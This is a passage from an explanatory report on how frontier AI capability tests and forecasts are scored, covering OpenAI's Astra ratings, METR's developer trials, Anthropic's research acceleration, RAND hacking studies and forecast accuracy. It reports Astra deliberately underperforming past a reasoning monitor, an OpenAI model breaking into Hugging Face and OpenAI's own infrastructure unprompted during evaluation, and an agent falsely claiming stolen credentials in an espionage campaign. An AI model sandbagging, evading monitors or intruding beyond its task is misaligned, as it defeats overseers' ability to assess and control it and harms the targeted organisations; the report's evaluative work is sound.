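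How evaluators count refusals can determine whether a model scores above or below a guide figure. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, where the guide figure is 80%, Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as right. OpenAI uses the higher score as a cautious upper bound.

Astra is good at underperforming undetected when told to, which adds to the doubt. On one set of questions, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate failures, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. A verdict that a model is *below* a threshold is therefore more doubtful than a verdict that it is above one. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, as High but not Critical, and that rating is harder to establish than Astra's.

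### Who checks the developer?

OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests, ran the most important ones and interpreted the results. It has an interest in a low rating, which would let it release a model sooner and with fewer restrictions. But it gave Astra the highest rating, "Critical", and delayed parts of its development, which is some evidence that the process can go against the company's immediate interest, although a "Critical" rating also makes a product sound impressive. OpenAI is probably more tempted to be lenient when judging the safeguards, because that judgement decides whether the model goes on sale.

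That judgement is the hardest for outsiders to check. OpenAI's published account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report and omits details that might help attackers. OpenAI also withheld the names and exact configurations of the products Astra broke into, because some copies may still be unpatched. That is a good reason for secrecy, but without the configurations outsiders cannot judge whether the targets were hardened. OpenAI could publish the configurations once users have installed the fixes, or show them to an independent examiner sooner.

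Short access also limits outside testing. For Astra's system card, AISI assessed how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning, but it had too little time to complete the tests in which Astra works as an agent. Irregular had enough access to praise the depth of the evaluation, but it worked with OpenAI's cooperation, and a company that depends on such access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

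OpenAI responds to the charge of weak testing by saying that it gives testers advantages that real attackers lack. Its internal red team could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' rules, and the outside companies could see which layer of protection had blocked them. If testers with these advantages find no serious jailbreak, that is more reassuring than the same result from testers with an ordinary account. But these advantages don't address the objection that OpenAI decides which jailbreaks are serious.

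In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to support independent assessments and to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release. Such institutions would help most if they could choose their own targets and define "hardened" before seeing the results. They would also have to contain the models they test. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models that broke into Hugging Face so that it could measure their full ability.

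## Comparing test scores with real work and real attacks

Programmers' ordinary work includes tasks that don't suit an AI and that an evaluator might not choose for a test. To find out how much AI helps programmers, researchers have to compare that work with and without it. METR has done this in two randomised trials, and the results point in opposite directions.

### METR's two trials

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. The trial then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but on average the developers' estimates of how AI affected their time were too favourable by about 40 percentage points.

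That result describes the tools of early 2025. In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
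| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

The last column is 1 ÷ (1 + change in time). Both later intervals include zero, so these estimates don't establish that AI made either group faster. METR still thinks it probably did, and by more than the table suggests, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks because they might have to do them without AI.

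One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose someone submits nine two-hour tasks, on which AI makes them 1.04 times as fast, and holds back one task of this kind. Including it would almost double the measured speed-up:

(9 × 2 + 20) ÷ (9 × 2 ÷ 1.04 + 2) = 38 ÷ 19.3 ≈ 1.97

This is an extreme case, and without AI the developer might never have spent 20 hours on that task. But it shows how a few missing tasks can hide most of the benefit.

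METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of the people who disliked working without AI. Some developers started a second task while an agent worked on the first, so their recorded times were unreliable. Others never finished tasks they had to do without AI.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial "now unreliable". A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, puts the overall speed-up from AI in the data at 6%, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer. Adjusting for the missing tasks and people, with inputs deliberately chosen to favour AI, raised the overall figure to 20%, which is still far below the speed-up many programmers report for themselves.

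### Why surveys give higher numbers

In April 2026 Anthropic published a staff survey in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The geometric mean of the reported productivity gains was fourfold. Some of the difference between the survey and METR's trials may be real, because Mythos Preview was a much stronger model than those in the trials and Anthropic's staff had early access to it.

Survey results also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the medians for how much more valuable their work was were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The two measures can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Building the dashboard by hand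 might have taken days, so the gain in speed is large, but the dashboard may add little value to the project.

A large gain on part of a job also becomes a smaller gain on the whole. If AI makes someone 4 times as fast on 47% of their work and doesn't affect the rest, the overall gain is

1 ÷ (0.53 + 0.47 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.54

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar estimate, putting the true gain at Anthropic at about 1.55x. It defines the gain as how much faster the staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing AI. By this definition, the company could gain much less than fourfold even if an employee truthfully reported a fourfold gain on current tasks.

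People may also misjudge the effect, as they did in METR's first trial. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the lowest gains of any group in the 2026 survey. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, though the staff may have overcorrected. METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

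For its survey, Anthropic polled about 130 people on Slack, the workplace messaging service, and published little about how it had worded the question. Its surveys for the two previous models had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) said in a May review that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its size and framing. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its own survey responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

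Counts of code don't depend on how productive people think they are, but they don't measure value. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding 8 times as much code per day as before AI. METR (2026) published an argument in July that this implies an uplift of more than 2 under standard economic assumptions. If extra code is still valuable, researchers gain directly from having more of it. If it isn't, they would write 8 times as much only if code had become at least 23 times faster to write, and the time saved would go into other work. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth about as much as before, which is doubtful if agents write longer programs than people do.

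### From faster staff to faster progress

To convert a gain in staff productivity into a faster pace of AI progress, Redwood Research uses a rough formula, in which L is how many times faster the staff work:

pace of progress = 1/3 + 2/3 × L^0.55

The first third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up. The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Progress is about 1.75 times as fast when L = 4, and 1.18 times as fast when L = 1.55.

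Anthropic said that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. If the observed uplift was 4, the required uplift would be about 40, but under Redwood Research's formula it is only 5.3. The formula's author says the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, but the two figures are so far apart that Anthropic's survey was probably measuring something else.

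### METR's study of Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the pace of progress more directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

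The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

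The data included models that Anthropic hadn't released, which make it much harder to argue that there was only a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read that way.

METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case the 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's published account doesn't show which is right.

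How much of the acceleration comes from AI is harder to say. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, according to Lorica, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Applying the 80% to the benchmark estimate gives

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

which agrees with the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast. If the true pace were 1.3 times the historical rate, the part due to AI would be only 1.24, and if it were 3, it would be 2.6.

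In Redwood Research's formula, a factor of 1.7 requires staff to work about 3.7 times as fast. With the other exponents its author considers plausible, the required speedup ranges from 2.8 to 11 times. So if METR is right, Anthropic's fourfold figure may have been about right by the autumn, even if it was too high in April. The two estimates are not fully independent, because METR also read the company's staff surveys.

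Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking much of this. According to METR, the company wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redactions therefore probably didn't reverse the conclusion, but outsiders can't judge how well METR weighed the evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

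Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of research as a warning threshold. In its public risk report in August, it said AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says they might already have crossed the threshold.

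Some news coverage left out the qualifications to METR's estimate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks and compares the current pace with the pace over a 19-month period.

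### Naam's comparison with internal work

Ramez Naam thinks forecasters rely on the wrong data. In late 2026, OpenAI and Google both published figures on how well agents do the work of the companies' own staff, and Naam compared these with the horizons expected from the same models' benchmark scores. The internal horizons in the table follow from his ratios, and all figures are for 80% reliability.

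| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon on internal work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Horizon extrapolated for the same models | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Ratio | 33 | 41 |
| Extrapolated horizon of the best model on 1 September | 26.7 hours | 26.7 hours |
| Ratio | 133 | 177 |

The ratios of 33 and 41 are better measures of the difference between tests and real work. The larger ratios compare each company's agents with the best model in the industry, so they also include the difference between models.

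Naam's extrapolated horizons come from converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a horizon on METR's scale, not from METR's own measurements. The conversion is probably roughly right. If the success curve is as steep as GPT-5's was, an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 36 hours, close to the work-week horizon that METR found for the newest models.

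The tasks are much less comparable. Researchers at OpenAI give agents whatever they are working on and, unlike METR, may leave half of the requirements unstated. Unstated requirements put AI at a real disadvantage, and a forecast about replacing engineers should account for that.

METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, a task that OpenAI counts as one hour could take METR's newcomers several hours. The same agent would then have a shorter time horizon by OpenAI's estimates, even if it did equally well on the same task.

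The definition of success also affects the ratio. In the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and the analysis left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, whereas METR's agents work alone. Naam's source is the November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's data that agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without help.

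Some of the staff's tasks may be impossible for any agent, for example because the agent lacks access to a system it needs. Naam lists this among the objections to his article. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even an extremely capable model's 80% horizon would be close to zero.

But impossible tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gap. On the curve used above, a model with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours should succeed on about 88% of three-hour tasks. To bring that down to 46%, almost half of the tasks would have to be impossible:

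1 − 0.46 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 48%

That seems too many for a company whose researchers use agents all day. The results also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. Errors in the time estimates would not easily produce such a difference.

The gap is smaller at 50% reliability. A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about a seventeenth of the extrapolated 36 hours. Using 80% reliability, as Naam does, therefore roughly doubles the ratio. Both figures are useful because employers need high reliability to leave an agent unsupervised but can accept less if staff check all its work.

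A constant ratio would not change the growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's latest rate of one every 3.6 months. Forecasters who require a benchmark horizon of a year for an Automated Coder already allow for a gap of that size. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

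Four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks changed as the agents improved. OpenAI found that researchers delegated more complex work over time. If they keep delegating harder tasks of the same length, the measured success rate can stay flat while the agents get better. OpenAI could test this by running its newest and oldest agents on the same sample of past requests.

Naam's data and METR's study of Anthropic can both be right. An agent that fails half of its three-hour tasks may still save researchers a lot of time if they can spot failures quickly and run many agents at once. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. They were also running more experiments per person than ever, although computing power had grown as well. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, so people were still choosing the direction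 of the work.

Findings on the overall effect differ between companies. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report from October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, even though AI is taking over some parts of it. In the same month, METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at about twice its former pace. Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI, another objection that Naam addresses, but the two conclusions also rest on different kinds of evidence. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing the sort of internal data that OpenAI has published, and without it nobody can make the comparison.

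### RAND's two studies of hacking

For hacking, the closest equivalent to METR's trials is an experiment that AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three multi-step attack exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. Some participants were novices and others had technical training. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

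On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Among those who completed an exercise, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI.

The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the novices' gain in speed. But the trial could have missed a fairly large benefit on the easiest exercise. With 157 people split in half and about half of them succeeding, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates is about 16 percentage points, and it is wider for novices alone. The results on the harder exercises, where nearly everybody failed, are better evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not turn ordinary people into capable attackers.

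AI helped novices most on the first questions of an exercise. Aguirre and colleagues think it did more to give them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, than to help with every step. Refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker who knew how to avoid refusals might have gained more.

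By June 2026, RAND had run the same exercises with Claude Code, a coding agent, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20 to run.

RAND's title puts these attacks "within reach of novices", but the study didn't test any novices. RAND's own researchers ran the agent, using simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepping in only when a process got stuck. A novice could plausibly do the same, but might also give up on installing the software or fail to notice that the agent had stalled. A second randomised trial, with novices using agents, would show how often that happens.

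In the first study, people had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out themselves, while in the second an agent did the work. The second study also used newer models, so comparing the two can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on the target, so a fresh target might have taken longer.

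Neither study had anyone defending the targets. RAND infers that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. That inference is much better supported for a neglected server than for a company with a security team.

### What real attacks establish

The best-documented attack by people using AI is the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The spies used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets and broke into a small number of them. People chose the targets and built the scaffold. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The AI sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

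If those percentages describe working time, each attack needed between a tenth and a fifth of the usual human effort, and the same team could have run 5 to 10 times as many attacks. Redwood Research warned that the share of coding work AI does is a poor guide to how much it helps, and the same applies to attacks. The group may have spent its remaining time on the hardest decisions, and might never have attempted some of the AI's work by hand.

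The campaign took place in the same period as RAND's first trial and used models of roughly the same generation. RAND's participants gained little, but most of them had no skill, agent or purpose-built scaffold. The spies had all three and broke into real organisations. Tests of a model alone, or of novices with a chatbot, can therefore underestimate what a skilled group will do with the same model.

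The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved even less human direction. Nobody told OpenAI's model to attack the company or watched it do so. OpenAI also found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and on 20 July it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. The incident shows that an AI can get into a real company's systems without a person choosing the target or guiding the attack. The Zero Energy range could not show this because the models in effect started with a foothold.

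These cases prove that such attacks are possible, but the success rate is unknown because nobody has published how many similar attempts failed. The known cases are also an unusual sample, because developers can't see what criminals do with downloaded models.

Incidents also provide little evidence about the newest models, because attackers take time to adopt them. Forecasters who wait for a well-documented attack with each model will always be assessing an earlier generation.

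### What defenders gain

Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a flaw and developing a way to exploit it. An attacker needs both, but a software maker can often fix a flaw without a finished exploit. A model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, as Claude Opus 5 was relative to Mythos 5, is therefore more useful to the maker than to an attacker, as long as the maker learns of the flaw first.

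Defenders can also benefit from the previously unknown flaws that Astra found during OpenAI's tests. Once a software maker fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against updated machines. Machines without the update remain vulnerable, and the fix can help attackers work out what the flaw was.

No study yet compares how much AI helps attackers and defenders under the same conditions. RAND notes that tests which measure only attacks leave out whatever AI does for defenders. A trial could give AI to the attackers, the defenders, both or neither, and record how many attacks succeed in each case. The results would come closer to predicting harm than the 18-point gain among RAND's novices, who faced no opposition.

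## Scoring past forecasts

Most current forecast dates for the main coding milestones fall in 2027 or later, so nobody can score them yet. But the same forecasters, and many others, also made predictions about 2025 and 2026, and the accuracy of those predictions shows how far to trust the later dates.

### Verdicts, Brier scores and pace ratios

The simplest way to score a forecast with a deadline is to mark it right or wrong. This treats a forecast that comes true a week late the same as one that never comes true, and it ignores how confident the forecaster was.

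For a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people for forecasts about 2025, and Epoch AI compared their answers with the results. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of cyber risk from low to medium, and 65% for the same change in the rating for models acting autonomously. For a rise from medium to high in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median was 30%. All three happened, so the average Brier score is

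((1 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.65)² + (1 − 0.30)²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. But three questions are far too few to judge anyone, and a single answer accounts for most of the total. Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same ones. A fourth question, about persuasion, got no score because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

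A scenario such as AI 2027 predicts a path, and its authors score it with a pace ratio. In its simplest form, this is the actual progress by some date divided by the progress the scenario predicted. AI 2027 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%:

(74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) ≈ 19%

The forecast was about ten points too high, but the pace ratio makes the error look enormous because the predicted rise was small. Averaging pace ratios across many predictions also hides which of them failed.

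### The grading of AI 2027

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put quantitative progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The reason is that seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven were exactly on schedule, the other eight averaged

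(15 × 75% − 7 × 100%) ÷ 8 ≈ 53%

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average because they see computing power as less central than what AI can do with it. The choice is reasonable, and it made their own scenario look worse.

The ratio also depends on which version of a prediction the grader uses. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model in which AI 2027's dates came true, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained a graphing error.

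Uplift scored 17%. One of the scenario's authors said in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had changed its mind about the starting level. The team wrote AI 2027 before METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down, and lowered its estimates afterwards. According to the AI Futures Project, the new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as the original estimate for early 2025. Uplift had therefore barely grown when measured from the original starting point, although the team believed it had grown significantly during the year.

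A preliminary update in July raised the overall pace to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Changes in method may explain some of the increase. The group had dropped its older predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss, and for late-2025 computing power. Dropping the benchmark predictions probably raised the measured pace, while dropping the computing power predictions probably lowered it.

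To turn the pace into a date, the forecasters stretch the time between the scenario's publication in April 2025 and the start of 2027, when they count its Automated Coder as arriving:

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ pace

A pace of 90% gives March 2027, and 70% gives October 2027. Both dates assume a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Allowing for that slowdown moved the scenario's final stretch, which runs from full coding automation to superintelligence. It had fallen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and it shifted to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

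The ratio leaves out the scenario's qualitative predictions. The authors thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well. In the chapter on mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects. The authors doubted this had happened, because they thought they would have heard about it. They had also predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by February they estimated the real lead at two months or less.

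In November, by contrast, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario had reached that level 24 months after publication, but only about 19 had passed, so progress on this measure was running at roughly 125% of the scenario's pace (24 ÷ 19). Their most aggressive model had assigned such a speed-up a probability of less than 4%, which gives a Brier score of at least 0.92.

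That score is no more reliable than METR's estimate, which is very uncertain. Still, closely related measures went from 17% to 125% in nine months, which suggests that the early estimates of uplift were too poor to grade any forecast against.

### Amodei's 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months" and that in twelve months it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The second prediction is almost impossible to score, because "may" is consistent with any outcome.

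The first forecast has a deadline of September 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. For the whole industry, the forecast failed badly. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade it. The chatbot gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code reaching production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for the forecast to be correct.

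At Anthropic alone, the forecast came true late. In October 2025 Amodei told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within the company, then said this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the average was closer to 50% of the code engineers merged into shared projects. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the share across the company was "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's later official figures were lower than Cherny's. The share was over 80% of merged code in May, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026), and over 90% of code contributions in September, according to the company's stock market prospectus, as reported in Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

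If the two official figures measure roughly the same thing, Anthropic probably passed 90% between May and September 2026, 8 to 12 months after Amodei's deadline. Redwood Research interpreted his words as a 65% chance of success within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.65² = 0.42. Redwood's own estimate of 9 to 15 months from the original prediction was closer, though perhaps slightly early.

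The share of code was a poor thing to predict, because it can reach 90% without people writing any less. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) accepted that AI might well be writing 90% of all new code by March 2026, but pointed out that much of it was for programs that nobody would otherwise have written. The prospectus illustrates the problem. Montoro reports that each engineer now contributes over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution. If AI wrote exactly 90% of that, the remaining tenth would still be 4.5 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. For people to be writing no more than they did then, AI's share would have to be at least

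1 − 1 ÷ 45 ≈ 98%

### A survey and a forecast of time horizons

The AI Digest's respondents also predicted what the best benchmark scores would be at the end of 2025. The last column shows the simple pace ratio for their median forecasts.

| Benchmark | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Actual score | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
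| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

Three of the starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which the organisers added several weeks after the survey opened. Some people had already answered using the older figures. With the earlier starting score of 55%, the pace for SWE-bench Verified rises to 78%.

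Among the benchmarks, the forecasts were furthest off on hacking. Epoch AI found two likely causes in the respondents' explanations. Some had relied on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

Most respondents expected AI to transform the world soon, yet they underestimated its revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy on one-year questions is little help in judging who is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

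gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End* describes a large miss. It reports that in early May 2026, top forecasters expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of the year, and that Claude Mythos reached it within weeks. The article is AI-generated, relies on a social media post, and omits the exact question and any probabilities, so the forecasts can't be properly scored from it. The reported horizon is plausible, because METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, which implies an 80% horizon of at least about three hours if its success curve is as steep as GPT-5's.

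But Mythos Preview had appeared in April, before the forecast. If the report is accurate, the forecasters failed to recognise what an existing model could do, which is a different mistake from misjudging how fast future models would improve.

### Trends and official statements about hacking

AISI twice estimated the doubling time for hacking tasks, first at eight months and then at 4.7, and the models of April 2026 exceeded both trends. AISI had said that its curve was not a prediction, so this was a forecasting error only for people who extended the curve. AISI calculated that including Mythos Preview, one of those models, shortened the doubling time for software tasks only from 4.2 months to 4. The jump in ability may have been larger in hacking than in software, or METR's software tasks may have been too short to show a similar jump.

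The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment published in early 2026, said that AI systems working without human help "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", and that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", as quoted by TechInformed. Newer test results can make the first statement out of date because it is about ability, but the second is about real attacks.

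| | Early 2026 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Agents lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors | GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy range in 12 of 12 runs |
| Real attacks | No fully autonomous attack reported | An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, with nobody directing it |

The statement about ability was out of date within months. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in April, though in only 3 of 10 attempts, and by December the claim was wrong even with the qualifier "reliably", at least for undefended networks. The experts were describing the evidence they had and did not forecast that the limit would last, but a reader who used their report for planning in the autumn would still have been badly misled.

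The record of real attacks changed much less. People made the main decisions in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, so it didn't contradict the report. The Hugging Face break-in had no human attacker. Neither was a case of a criminal setting a goal and leaving the rest to AI, and the successful tests don't show that such a case has occurred.

### Do the errors lean one way?

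The boldest forecasts of early 2025, Amodei's and AI 2027's, predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2026 most errors were underestimates, including all those about hacking, which may be partly because people had less data on hacking than on coding. But Mythos Preview alone exceeded AISI's trends, apparently beat the forecast of time horizons, and went beyond the ability described in the Safety Report, so those three misses should count as closer to one error than to three.

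Correcting for the last error has not worked well either. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster moved towards later dates because progress had been slower than he had feared. He expected 2026 to be a bit slower than 2025, but reversed that view in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its model's date for full coding automation three to five years later, then brought its forecasts forward again in 2026. In August Lifland was glad that he had set his date for the Superhuman Coder at 2030 when his model gave December 2028. Neither date had arrived, but the later one now seemed more accurate to him. By November he had changed his mind and expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, usually a later milestone, in 2027.

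He was also grading himself, as most forecasters in this field do. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". An error of that size is small for a ten-year forecast but very large for one of three to six months. Self-grading is less of a problem when others can redo it, as they can with Lifland and Kokotajlo, who published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its outcome.

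The wording of a forecast tends to change in the forecaster's favour. "The code" in Amodei's forecast was later narrowed to the code at Anthropic, and then to the code of many teams there. In January 2026, another article in Fortune (2026) restated his forecast as "up to 90%" within six to nine months, and called it largely true at Anthropic.

Critics and admirers can also support almost any view of forecasters by picking a famous hit or miss afterwards. A long list of many people's forecasts, such as *2025 in AI predictions*, is a better guide. One forecast on the list was that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best model the list cites had 37.2% by then. Even a list like this probably makes forecasters look more excitable than they are, because people notice and write down bold predictions more often than dull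 ones.

In March 2025 Amodei was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years, so this forecast may stay open until March 2029. His Brier score will be between 0.04 and 0.09 if he is right and between 0.49 and 0.64 if he is wrong. Anthropic has separately predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define what that would mean before the date arrives, since without a definition both sides could claim to have been right.

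## How governments use the forecasts

Governments have to act before anyone can check the forecasts for 2027 and later. During 2026 they used forecasts and test results to advise organisations on their defences and, in the United States, to decide who could use the newest models. Advice needs less evidence than restricting access, because its mistakes do less harm. A company that replaces an ageing server because of an exaggerated forecast is still safer, but withdrawing a model by mistake takes a useful tool away from everyone who relied on it.

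### Warnings and advice

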